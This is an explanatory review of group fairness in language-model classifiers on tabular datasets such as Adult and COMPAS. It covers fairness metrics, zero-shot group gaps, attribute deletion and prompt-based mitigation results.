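# Group fairness in language-model classifiers: what in-context learning and fine-tuning change, and what bias remains

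## How a language model classifies people, and how group gaps are measured

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to separate applicants who will probably repay a loan from those who will probably default, and courts use them to estimate who will reoffend. Group fairness concerns how such decisions differ between groups of people. It compares rates across groups rather than assessing whether any one person got the right decision. The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, race or age. The favourable outcome is the class that benefits the person, such as a good credit rating or a prediction of no further offence.

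Most research on group fairness deals with traditional classifiers, which learn only from a table of past cases. Examples are logistic regression and the random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. Large language models, which came to the task later, first learn to predict text from a huge body of writing (pretraining). A user can then describe a person in words and ask for a label. The main attraction is that this needs few or no labelled cases. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, cite earlier work in which a language model with some further training beat standard statistical models until the training set reached tens or hundreds of cases.

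Language models learn from human writing, which is full of stereotypes about who earns well and who commits crimes, and they may apply those stereotypes to the person in the prompt. In *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a random forest and a small neural network, and found that GPT-3.5 produced wider gaps between groups on two of three datasets. Much of the later work examines how far instructions, examples or further training can narrow those gaps, and whether the remaining gaps come from pretraining.

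### From a table row to a decision

Adult, a dataset of American survey respondents from 1994, contains a row for a 24-year-old woman who works 40 hours a week in a private-sector sales job. She has some college education, has never married and reports no capital gains or losses. The task is to predict whether she earns more than $50,000 a year.

Liu and colleagues turn the row into text by writing each of its ten features as a column name, a colon and a value, such as "sex: Female" or "age: 24". Researchers call this step serialization. Before this text, Liu and colleagues put a task description ("You must predict if income exceeds $50K/yr") and the two permitted answers. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the model continues with one of those answers.

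Studies differ in which features they include and how they word them, so two studies of the same dataset may ask the model rather different questions. Adult has 14 features, and Liu and colleagues dropped race and native country to concentrate on sex. They kept "relationship", whose values include husband and wife, so deleting the line that gives the sex would not conceal it for most married people. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) joins each feature's name and value with "is" instead of a colon. Cruz and colleagues begin by telling the model that the person answered a survey of US residents in 2018, because a language model would not otherwise know which population the data describe, whereas a traditional classifier learns this from its training data. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024)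 adds a paragraph on the kinds of people who tend to earn above the income threshold, derived from training data and rewritten by GPT-4.

There are also two ways to read the answer. One is to take whichever label the model writes. The other uses the probabilities behind the text. Cruz and colleagues offer the two income brackets as options A and B and look at the probability the model assigns to each letter as the next piece of text. The probability of the favourable option becomes a score $f(x)$ for the person $x$, and a threshold $\tau$, usually 0.5, turns the score into a decision:

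$$\hat{Y} = 1 \ \text{ if } f(x) > \tau, \quad \text{otherwise } \hat{Y} = 0.$$

Moving the threshold changes how many people in each group receive the favourable outcome, so a measured gap depends on both the model and the threshold. A study that collects only the model's written label has no threshold to adjust. Where there is one, the default of 0.5 may be a poor choice. In tests of 17 models, Cruz and colleagues found that the scores were strongly predictive but badly calibrated. (When scores are calibrated, 70% of the people who score 0.7 have the outcome.) Models trained to follow instructions were overconfident when they chose between lettered options. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, advise refitting the raw probabilities on labelled examples before using them.

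The methods of adaptation each alter a different part of this process:

- Zero-shot classification is the process just described, with a task description and no labelled examples.
- A fairness instruction adds a sentence to the task description, such as a request to give women and men the favourable label equally often.
- In-context learning places labelled examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt ahead of the person to classify and leaves the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) unchanged.
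- Label flipping is in-context learning with deliberately wrong labels on the demonstrations, either to counteract a bias or to study it.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled records, which changes the weights themselves.

Fine-tuning uses far more task data than in-context learning. Liu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations in a prompt and Li and colleagues used 16, while both teams fine-tuned on the whole training set.

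### The datasets

Most of the evidence comes from a few tabular datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the datasets used in more than 500 articles on fair machine learning and found Adult in 118, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. Studies of language models also use a table of Taiwanese credit card clients and a family of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey.

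A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label in the data is the favourable outcome, and it differs between the groups in these tables. The rates below for Adult and COMPAS follow from figures in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026), and those for the two credit datasets from figures in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021).

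| Dataset | Records | Favourable outcome | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | income above $50,000 | women / men | 10.9% / 30.4% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 after cleaning | no reoffending within two years | African-American / white | 47.7% / 60.9% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | good credit risk | women / men | 64.8% / 72.3% |
| Taiwanese credit | 30,000 | no default next month | women / men | 79.2% / 75.8% |

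Adult's main weakness is its $50,000 income threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data back to its census source and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all women in the data therefore have the unfavourable label, so a model can classify most of them correctly by always predicting low income. A logistic regression reached 92.7% accuracy on women, against 85% overall. When Ding and colleagues varied the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000, both the size of the group gaps and the apparent success of methods meant to close them changed.

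The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that American courts use to score defendants. ProPublica journalists assembled the data from Broward County, Florida, to audit the tool for racial bias. The label is meant to record reoffending but records new arrests, which Fabris and colleagues point out depend on where and how the police patrol. They also list clerical errors and the lack of a standard for cleaning the data. Liu and colleagues include a risk category among the features in their prompt, so the language model receives an earlier assessment of the defendant along with the facts.

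German Credit has worse problems, at least for questions about sex. The loans date from 1973 to 1975, the bank had already approved every applicant in the file, and the sample contains a higher share of bad loans than the bank really had. Sex and marital status share one column, and one of its codes covers single men as well as women who are married, divorced or separated. Fabris and colleagues write that retrieving the applicants' sex "is simply not possible". Liu and colleagues still extract it from that column, as many others have, and the base rates by sex in the table above have the same defect. Any gap between women and men on this dataset is noisy at best. Some studies use age instead, which the coding error does not affect.

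The 2005 Taiwanese data can mislead in a different way, because women in them default less often than men. The group that researchers usually treat as disadvantaged therefore has the higher base rate of non-default.

Ding and colleagues built the American Community Survey (ACS) tasks to replace Adult, and two of them recur in work on language models. The ACS Income task is to predict whether a working person over 16 earns more than $50,000, the same threshold as in Adult, which keeps results comparable. It has 1.66 million records for 2018. The ACS Public Coverage task is to predict whether a person under 65 with an income below $30,000 has public health insurance, with coverage coded as 1. Sex, race and age are available as protected attributes, and the data are newer and far better documented than Adult. Group gaps differ considerably between states, and a model trained on data from one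 state behaves unpredictably in another. Cherepanova and colleagues tested on 1,000 people per task, all from New York, which limits how far their results generalize to the country.

### The measures

Write $d$ for the disadvantaged group, $a$ for the advantaged group, $Y$ for the true label and $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction, with 1 as the favourable outcome in both cases. The statistical parity gap compares how often each group receives the favourable prediction:

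$$\Delta_{SP} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid d) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a).$$

The true labels play no part in it. (Demographic parity is another name for the same idea.) The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison, but only among people whose true label is favourable:

$$\Delta_{EO} = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, d) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, a).$$

Each term here is a true positive rate (TPR), the share of people whose true label is favourable who also get the favourable prediction. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people whose true label is unfavourable who get the favourable prediction. Because the favourable outcome is coded as positive, a false positive is a mistake in the person's favour. In COMPAS, it means predicting that someone will not reoffend when the police later arrested them.

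Equalized odds is the requirement that both rates match across groups. The average odds difference reduces the violation to one number, which Li and colleagues define as

$$AOD = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|FPR_d - FPR_a| + |TPR_d - TPR_a|\right).$$

Le Quy and colleagues add the same two differences without halving the sum, so their measure can reach 2, while Xian and colleagues report only the larger difference.

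Ratios replace subtraction with division. The disparate impact ratio is

$$DI = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid d)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a)},$$

and 1 means parity. American employment practice uses this form: under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 counts as a sign of adverse impact. Cherepanova and colleagues always divide the smaller rate by the larger, so their ratio cannot exceed 1 and does not reveal which group is ahead. Ratios and differences can leave quite different impressions. If a model selects 2% of women and 4% of men, the gap is only -0.02, while the ratio is 0.5.

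All signed gaps below are the disadvantaged group's rate minus the advantaged group's, so a negative number means the disadvantaged group fares worse. Liu and colleagues and Barach use the same order, Le Quy and colleagues reverse it, and Li and colleagues discard the sign. Without the sign, a method that overcorrects and leaves men 0.05 behind looks the same as one that leaves women 0.05 behind.

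Some authors code reoffending or default as 1 instead of 0. This only reverses the sign of the statistical parity gap, but it changes which people equal opportunity compares, from those who did not reoffend or default to those who did.

### Why the gaps cannot all be zero

A classifier for Adult that never made a mistake would give the favourable prediction to exactly the people who earn more than $50,000, who are 10.9% of women and 30.4% of men by Barach's count. *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data* (2023) gives the same shares, rounded to 11% and 30%. The classifier's statistical parity gap would be 0.109 - 0.304 = -0.195, and its disparate impact ratio would be 0.36, far below four-fifths. Its equal opportunity gap and average odds difference would both be zero.

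Real classifiers make mistakes. Let $p_g$ be the base rate of group $g$. The share of the group that receives the favourable prediction consists of correct positives and false ones:

$$q_g = TPR_g \, p_g + FPR_g \,(1 - p_g).$$

If the classifier treats both groups alike in the sense of equalized odds, the same TPR and FPR apply to each, and subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

$$\Delta_{SP} = (TPR - FPR)\,(p_d - p_a).$$

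Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.07 for both women and men, but the true label is favourable for a smaller share of women, by 19.5 percentage points. The gap in favourable predictions is then (0.6 - 0.07) × (-0.195) = -0.103. About 12.8% of women and 23.1% of men get the favourable prediction, although the error rates are identical.

The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. A classifier whose TPR equals its FPR is useless, because high earners are no more likely than anyone else to get the favourable prediction. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves the same result geometrically. It plots a line for each group showing the pairs of error rates compatible with parity, and the two lines cross only where TPR and FPR are equal. A model that gives everyone the same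 answer has equal TPR and FPR, and all its gaps are zero. GPT-3.5 came close to this on German Credit, where it rated almost all applicants good.

Suppose we impose statistical parity in the Adult example by raising the share of women classified as positive to 23.1%. If their true positive rate stays at 0.6, their false positive rate must rise from 0.07 to about 0.186. The statistical parity and equal opportunity gaps are then both zero, but the difference in false positive rates raises the average odds difference from zero to 0.058.

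When fairness measures conflict, choosing between them is a question of values as much as statistics. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), arguing in part that a perfectly accurate predictor always satisfies it. A perfect predictor violates statistical parity whenever base rates differ between groups, as *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) also notes. This counts against statistical parity if the labels are sound. The argument is much weaker if the labels result from discrimination, because reproducing them perfectly is then a poor goal.

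A moderately accurate classifier with equal error rates would produce a statistical parity gap of about -0.1 on Adult. A gap more negative than -0.195 means that the classifier exaggerates the difference already in the labels.

Measured gaps also depend on the test set, however. Some studies of language models test on artificially balanced samples, with equal numbers for each combination of group and label. Both groups then have a base rate of 50%, which removes the part of the statistical parity gap caused by differing base rates. Li and colleagues ran the same methods on balanced and random samples of 512 people from Adult. On the random samples, the average statistical parity gap was 138.4% larger and the equal opportunity gap was 49.7% larger. Base rates cannot explain the second increase, because a true positive rate does not depend on how many high earners the sample contains. Chance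 is a likelier cause. A random sample of 512 includes only about 18 women with high incomes, compared with 128 in a balanced one, so their true positive rate is noisier, and noise inflates an average of absolute gaps. Li and colleagues are right that balanced tests understate the statistical parity gap, but some of the increase they report in the other measures may be noise.

### Bias in the labels and bias from pretraining

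One source of gaps in a language model's decisions can be the task's own data. The Adult dataset records a real inequality in income, and any model that learns from its labels will learn that women earn less. COMPAS uses arrests to measure reoffending, so its labels may overstate reoffending in heavily policed neighbourhoods. A classifier with equal true positive rates across groups on such labels is fair with respect to arrests, but Fabris and colleagues stress that it may still be unfair with respect to actual offences.

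The other source is pretraining, where a model can learn to associate women with low pay before it is given any data from Adult. Tests for stereotypes in generated text are designed to detect this kind of bias, but they are an unreliable way to predict group gaps. Cherepanova and colleagues note that a model free of stereotypes can still produce unequal selection rates when the classes are unevenly distributed across groups. Xian and colleagues consider it unclear whether removing stereotypes from a model improves group fairness, because group fairness depends on the task's data.

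Traditional classifiers are a useful control. A random forest trained on Adult learns only from that table, so its gap reflects the table's labels and features. A zero-shot language model receives no labels from the task, so any link it makes between a person's description and income comes from its earlier training. Liu and colleagues base much of their case for inherited bias on this contrast, but it needs careful interpretation because the features also differ between groups. Men in Adult work longer hours on average, so a model that ignored sex and predicted high income from long hours alone would still favour them.

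## The gap before any mitigation

Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both measured zero-shot gaps alongside those of traditional classifiers, using different language models and partly different datasets.

### How the two studies work

Liu and colleagues tested one language model, GPT-3.5, on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, and averaged five runs of each experiment. For comparison, they trained a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network with three hidden layers. They treated sex as the protected attribute on Adult and German Credit, and race on COMPAS, where they compared African-American defendants with everyone else. They used a single prompt design for each dataset and warned that other models or prompts might give different results.

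Li and colleagues defined six tasks, each pairing a dataset with an attribute: Adult by sex and race, COMPAS by sex and race, and Taiwanese credit by sex and age. They ran each task three times, holding out a random fifth of the records for testing each time, so the test sets keep the natural mix of groups and labels. They trained four kinds of traditional classifier (logistic regression, random forest, support vector machine and deep neural network), first with no mitigation and then with eight mitigation methods, which adjust the training data, the training objective or the finished predictions, or combine several models. They also ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, first zero-shot and then with eight methods that select or relabel the demonstrations in its prompt. They repeated the language-model tests on Adult with four stronger models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2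 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

### GPT-3.5

On Adult, GPT-3.5 predicted a high income for 6.5% of women and 46.4% of men, a statistical parity gap of -0.399. The true shares are about 10.9% and 30.4%, so it predicted high incomes too rarely for women and too often for men, and the gap was about twice what perfect predictions would produce. Among people who really earned more than $50,000, it identified 84.0% of the men but only 35.7% of the women. This is an equal opportunity gap of -0.483, compared with 0.123 (ignoring the sign) for the neural network. Combined with the base rates, these figures also imply a false positive rate of about 30% for men and 3% for women.

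Accuracy does not reveal this. GPT-3.5 classified 89.8% of women and 74.2% of men correctly, but labelling every woman a low earner would have been correct about 89% of the time, so the higher accuracy for women does not by itself show an advantage.

On COMPAS, GPT-3.5 predicted no reoffending for 39.5% of African-American defendants and 81.7% of the others, a gap of -0.423. Among defendants who did not reoffend according to the data, it predicted this correctly for 56.0% and 89.3%, a gap of -0.334. The random forest's gaps were -0.271 and -0.199, and the neural network's were almost the same. All three models were about 66% accurate, so GPT-3.5's wider gaps did not come with better predictions. The random forest also exaggerated the difference between groups, since the base rates of African-American and white defendants differ by only 13 percentage points.

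German Credit appears to be the exception only because GPT-3.5 called nearly everyone a good risk, including 98.0% of women and 98.4% of men. The statistical parity gap was -0.004, and the equal opportunity gap was 0.028 in women's favour. Accuracy was 47.1% for women and 55.6% for men. These figures imply that good risks were much rarer in the test set than in the full dataset, where they make up about 70% of cases. Liu and colleagues suspect that the dataset's vague features make the task too hard for a language model.

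Other studies have found small gaps in models that could not do the task. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested models without instruction tuning, some of them trained with differential privacy. In zero-shot tests on Adult, the models performed at chance and showed negligible gaps by race. On COMPAS, they gave the same answer for everyone.

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026), a study done with a nonprofit that serves homeless people, tested how well two Llama models (Meta's open-weight family) could predict which of four levels of housing each client would reach. The models were right 33.1% and 23.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. On average, a group's true positive rate differed from the overall rate by 0.028 and 0.012, versus 0.071 for a random forest with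 61.2% accuracy. When the prompt for the first model highlighted the client's best earlier placement, its accuracy rose to 61.5% and this average difference rose to 0.042. That is still smaller than the random forest's difference at similar accuracy, which suggests that a competent zero-shot model need not be less fair than a traditional one. However, the test set had only about 70 of the dataset's 471 clients, so the random forest's larger difference could easily be due to chance.

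### Newer models

Li and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini are mixed. The table compares the model's zero-shot gaps with the average gaps of the four traditional classifiers before mitigation. All values are unsigned.

| Task | Statistical parity, traditional | Statistical parity, GPT-4o-mini | Equal opportunity, traditional | Equal opportunity, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.262 | 0.096 | 0.179 |
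| Adult, race | 0.098 | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.161 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.284 | 0.236 | 0.221 | 0.149 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.287 | 0.608 | 0.236 | 0.778 |
| Credit, sex | 0.021 | 0.087 | 0.011 | 0.194 |
| Credit, age | 0.053 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

On COMPAS, the equal opportunity gap by race was 0.778. This means that, among people who did not reoffend, the model was right about at least 77.8% of one group and at most 22.2% of the other. Its overall accuracy was 64.3%, almost the same as the traditional classifiers' 64.6%, so someone looking only at accuracy would miss the gap.

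GPT-4o-mini had a smaller sex gap on COMPAS and a smaller age gap on credit default than the traditional classifiers. The COMPAS result looks real, because accuracy was again almost equal. The credit result is weaker evidence. Li and colleagues' accuracy and recall figures imply that GPT-4o-mini labelled about 93% of clients as non-defaulters and caught only about 15% of actual defaulters, half as many as the traditional classifiers did. Some of its small gap therefore has the same cause as GPT-3.5's on German Credit.

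The 0.194 for credit by sex is probably a mistake. The same figures imply that about 95% of non-defaulters got the favourable label, so the rates for women and men cannot differ by more than about 0.12. The number may be the gap among defaulters instead. The statistical parity gap of 0.087 does not have this problem and is still four times the traditional one.

Stronger models did not remove the gap on Adult. Zero-shot GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but its statistical parity gap by sex was the same (0.262) and its equal opportunity gap was larger (0.316). Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gaps were close to GPT-5's, at 0.250 and 0.289. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the widest gaps, at 0.445 and 0.492, about the same as GPT-3.5's. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the smallest equal opportunity gap of these four models, at 0.142, but its statistical parity gap was 0.290. All four had wider gaps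 than the average for traditional models on both measures, by race as well as by sex. Li and colleagues did not run them on COMPAS, so it is unclear whether they would share GPT-4o-mini's very large gap by race.

Cruz and colleagues also found large differences between models when they compared scores by race on ACS Income. Two instruction-trained models, Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B, scored Black people an average of 0.17 and 0.13 lower, respectively, than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. The other models showed no such striking difference, and some models without instruction training overestimated Black people's chances of a high income.

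### Deleting the protected attribute

If a model's answers depend on the person's stated sex or race, removing that information from the prompt should narrow the gap between groups. Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on the Adult and COMPAS datasets.

| Dataset and measure | Attribute in the prompt | Attribute deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, statistical parity | -0.399 | -0.287 |
| Adult, equal opportunity | -0.483 | -0.273 |
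| COMPAS, statistical parity | -0.423 | -0.239 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | -0.334 | -0.157 |

The stated attribute accounts for 43% of the equal opportunity gap on Adult and 53% on COMPAS. Liu and colleagues read the drop as further evidence of bias inherent in GPT-3.5. It shows that the model used sex and race directly, even without labelled examples in the prompt. But sex does predict income in Adult, and a random forest given that column would use it too. The drop alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a stereotype from accurate knowledge of who earned what in 1994. The overshoot is harder to explain that way, since GPT-3.5 predicted high incomes for far more men, and fewer women, than the labels contain.

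After deletion, GPT-3.5's gap on Adult is -0.273, still more than twice the neural network's, even though the neural network had access to sex. On COMPAS, GPT-3.5's gap is -0.157, smaller than the random forest's -0.199. A random forest retrained without race would be a better comparison, but the extra gap GPT-3.5 showed over traditional classifiers on COMPAS seems to depend on the word "African-American" appearing in the input.

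Even after the protected attribute is removed, a gap can persist because of proxies, which are features that correlate with the attribute, alone or in combination. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) calls removing the attribute "fairness through unawareness" and considers it ineffective because other features encode the same information. In the Adult dataset, for example, a line such as "relationship: Wife" still reveals the person's sex. Language models may be especially good at making such inferences. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) cites an argument that general-purpose models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from their inputs.

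A proxy can also widen a gap without the model inferring anyone's sex. Being a husband may itself predict a high income, just as working long hours does. Replacing "Husband" and "Wife" with "Spouse" would help to separate this effect from that of inferring sex, because the prompt would still show that the person was married. Removing every proxy is rarely a good option. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* points out that when creditworthiness differs systematically between groups, the features that reveal the group may also be critical for predicting who will repay.

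On COMPAS, the inputs reveal less about the group. Xian and colleagues removed race and sex from the prompt, then predicted race from a language model's output probabilities with a balanced accuracy of 65.6%, compared with 50% for chance. So most of the remaining gap on COMPAS probably comes from features that differ between the groups, such as the number of earlier offences, rather than from the model inferring a defendant's race.

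### Other causes of a zero-shot gap

One of those features is the COMPAS tool's own risk category. ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future offenders more often than white ones. A model that copied the risk category would reproduce that gap without any stereotypes of its own. Copying can fully explain why GPT-3.5 did worse than the random forest, which had the same feature, only if GPT-3.5 relied on that feature more heavily. Running the prompt without the risk category would test this.

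A badly placed decision threshold is another possible cause. Cruz and colleagues measured how well each model ranks people on ACS Income, as the probability that a randomly chosen high earner scores above a randomly chosen low earner. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 without instruction training reached 0.81, slightly better than a logistic regression at 0.79. But at the default threshold of 0.5 it was only 38% accurate, compared with 74% for the logistic regression. An instruction-trained Gemma model from Google ranked people even better (0.84) but was only 37% accurate, because it predicted a high income for almost everyone.

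A bad threshold can therefore hide a gap as well as create one. The Gemma model would show almost no gap at a threshold of 0.5, but could show a large one at a more sensible threshold. On Adult, a bad threshold explains at most part of GPT-3.5's gap. The model gave the favourable label to too many men and too few women, and moving a single threshold cannot correct both errors.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When Cruz and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a numerical probability instead of a choice between lettered options, its accuracy on ACS Income rose from 74% to 78% and its average calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The same change raised one Gemma model's accuracy from 37% to 73% and lowered that of the largest Llama 3 model without instruction training from 70% to 54%. These figures measure accuracy, not group gaps, but such large changes move many people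 across the threshold, and there is no reason to expect them to affect women and men equally. A zero-shot gap measured with one prompt is therefore best read as a property of both the model and the prompt.

Finally, the model's training data may have included the dataset. Adult has been on the internet for decades, often in tutorials that print its first few rows. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and Caruana, 2024) distinguishes between knowing about a dataset, learning its statistical patterns and memorizing its rows. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could name Adult's columns, generate artificial records with realistic correlations and reproduce the opening rows of the file, but they failed every test of recall for rows elsewhere in it. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) repeated the tests on other models, and for two of them, none of 25 runs on Adult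 showed signs of recalling a full row or a missing value.

In a longer paper with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested whether familiarity with a dataset inflates the models' accuracy. They gave the models 20 labelled examples, then changed the format of the data without changing the task. Across five familiar datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 6 percentage points. On Adult, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell less, from 78% to 75%, when they renamed the columns and rounded the numbers. On an ACS Income dataset built from the 2022 survey, which the models showed no sign of having seen, accuracy stayed at 77% or 78%. It dropped below 60% only when they replaced the column names with labels such as X1 and rescaled the values, so the models were relying heavily on what the words mean.

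Memorized labels would not explain the gaps on Adult, because a model that remembered every answer would have an equal opportunity gap of zero. Memorization would therefore make GPT-3.5 look fairer than it is. A more serious problem arises if GPT-3.5 learned Adult's statistics during pretraining. Part of its association between men and high incomes may then come from Adult itself, which makes it harder to separate bias in the task data from bias from pretraining. Lee and colleagues' client records are less likely to have this problem, because they came from a nonprofit's own files rather than a public benchmark.

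## Instructions that ask the model to be fair

Adding a sentence to the prompt is the cheapest way to try to narrow a group gap. It needs no labelled examples, and it works on commercial models whose weights the user cannot change. Cherepanova and colleagues wrote three such sentences for Adult, each with a different aim:

- Ignore the attribute: "Ignore sex completely when making predictions."
- Equalize selection rates: "Assign positive label to females and males at the same rate."
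- Favour the disadvantaged group: "Assign positive label to females slightly more often than to males."

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable prediction. Cherepanova and colleagues found that instructions to be fair brought groups' selection rates closer together in some of the four models they tested, but they had trouble finding an instruction that worked consistently in all four.

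### What each instruction can achieve

Suppose a model perfectly obeys an instruction to ignore sex. Let $x$ stand for everything else in the prompt and $h(x)$ for the probability of a favourable prediction given $x$. Since sex has no influence, $h(x)$ is the same for women and men, and the statistical parity gap is

$$\Delta_{SP} = \sum_x h(x)\,\left[P(x \mid d) - P(x \mid a)\right].$$

A model that ignores sex has a statistical parity gap of zero if both groups have the same features, but in real data they do not. If a model predicts a high income for everyone who works more than 50 hours a week, and 5% of women and 15% of men do so, the gap is -0.10 even though the model did not use sex. An instruction to ignore the attribute therefore cannot remove proxy effects. Deleting sex from the prompt left most of GPT-3.5's statistical parity gap on Adult, and an instruction could reduce the gap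 further only by also stopping the model from inferring sex from entries such as "Wife".

An instruction to equalize selection rates has the right goal, but the model cannot check whether the rates match, because it usually classifies one person per prompt and has no record of its other decisions. It can only favor one group by an amount the instruction does not specify.

Asking the model to favour the disadvantaged group has the same problem, and the user must also know which group the model disadvantages. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models as résumé screeners and found that GPT-3.5 selected men 1.92 percentage points more often than women, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. Telling one of the newer models to favour women could therefore widen its gap. The instruction may also face a legal obstacle because it makes the decision depend on sex. *Measuring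 and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) notes that American mortgage lenders collect data on protected characteristics for later analysis but may not use them in decisions.

Most experiments on lending and hiring use pairs of prompts that are identical except for a name or a stated race. Both groups then have the same $x$, so a model that follows an instruction to ignore the attribute has a gap of zero. The same model could still select the two groups at very different rates among real applicants. *PopResume* (2026) makes the related criticism that inserting demographic details into a fixed résumé breaks their natural relationship with the rest of the résumé. Success in a paired test shows that the model has stopped responding to the attribute itself, but it does not show statistical parity.

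### Using measured selection rates to improve the prompt

Cherepanova and colleagues also tried three automated methods, which give the model or the training procedure information about the gap. They aimed for statistical parity between women and men on Adult, German Credit and the two ACS tasks, using open models from the Llama 3 and Mistral families and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. (They also tested a way of choosing demonstrations.)

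In the first method, the language model rewrites the fairness instruction. In a separate prompt, the researchers ask it for a new one-sentence instruction and include three earlier attempts, the fairest so far and two picked at random. Each attempt is listed with its parity ratio (the lower selection rate divided by the higher) and the selection rates for women and men. One example has a ratio of 0.66, from rates of 23% for women and 35% for men. The researchers then measure the new instruction's effect on the same model's classifications of people, and repeat the cycle for 100 rounds. This took about 35 hours of processor time per model and dataset.

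Soft prompt tuning replaces words with numbers. A language model converts each piece of text into a vector before processing it, and this method trains 50 such vectors directly while the model's own weights stay fixed. The vectors start from the task instructions and do not have to correspond to any real words. Cherepanova and colleagues trained them on 1,000 people, using the model's own zero-shot answers in place of true labels. The training minimizes

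$$L = L_{\text{labels}} + 0.5\,\left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid d) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a)\right|,$$

where $L_{\text{labels}}$ penalizes departures from the zero-shot answers and the second term penalizes unequal probabilities of the favourable label within each batch of 50 or 60 people. The method took about 120 hours per model and dataset, and it requires access to the model's internals.

In self-refinement, the model classifies a batch of 40 people and works out the selection rates for women and men. If the rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, it finds people near the borderline and flips their labels. Cherepanova and colleagues used only their two larger models for this method because it depends on strong reasoning.

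The table shows results before and after each method on two of the four datasets.

| Model and method | Adult, parity ratio | Adult, accuracy | ACS Public Coverage, parity ratio | ACS Public Coverage, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B, rewritten instruction | 0.51 → 0.95 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 0.83 → 0.99 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten instruction | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.96 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
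| Mistral 7B, rewritten instruction | 0.36 → 0.55 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 0.49 → 0.94 | 0.67 → 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B, soft prompt | 0.36 → 0.90 | 0.83 → 0.75 | 0.49 → 0.92 | 0.67 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, self-refinement | 0.53 → 0.89 | 0.78 → 0.71 | 0.81 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-refinement | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.63 → 0.64 |

Rewriting the instruction gave the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy. On Adult, Mixtral went from selecting one group half as often as the other to selecting both at nearly the same rate, and lost one percentage point of accuracy. Mistral 7B was the exception, as 100 rounds of rewriting only brought its ratio of selection rates on Adult to 0.55. The soft prompt raised that ratio to 0.90, but accuracy fell by eight percentage points.

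Two of the accuracy losses on Adult leave the model less accurate than a program that predicts a low income for everyone. About 24% of people in the dataset have high incomes, so that program would be right about 76% of the time. Claude after self-refinement is right 73% of the time and Mistral with a soft prompt 75%, although, unlike the program, both identify some high earners.

The parity ratios also look better than they should, because of how Cherepanova and colleagues chose the prompts. They had set aside 50 labelled people to measure accuracy, but considered this group too small to measure parity, so they measured parity on the test set. They then took the instructions whose test-set ratio was at least 0.9 and reported the one with the best accuracy on the 50 people. The Adult test set has 1,000 people, roughly a third of them women. If a model's true selection rate were 23% for both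 sexes, chance would typically produce a measured ratio of about 0.9 in a sample of that size. A search over 100 instructions can therefore find some that look fairer on this sample than they would on new people. Chance cannot explain a rise from 0.51 to 0.95, but the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 means little. The same problem affects the soft prompts, which the researchers picked from several stages of training.

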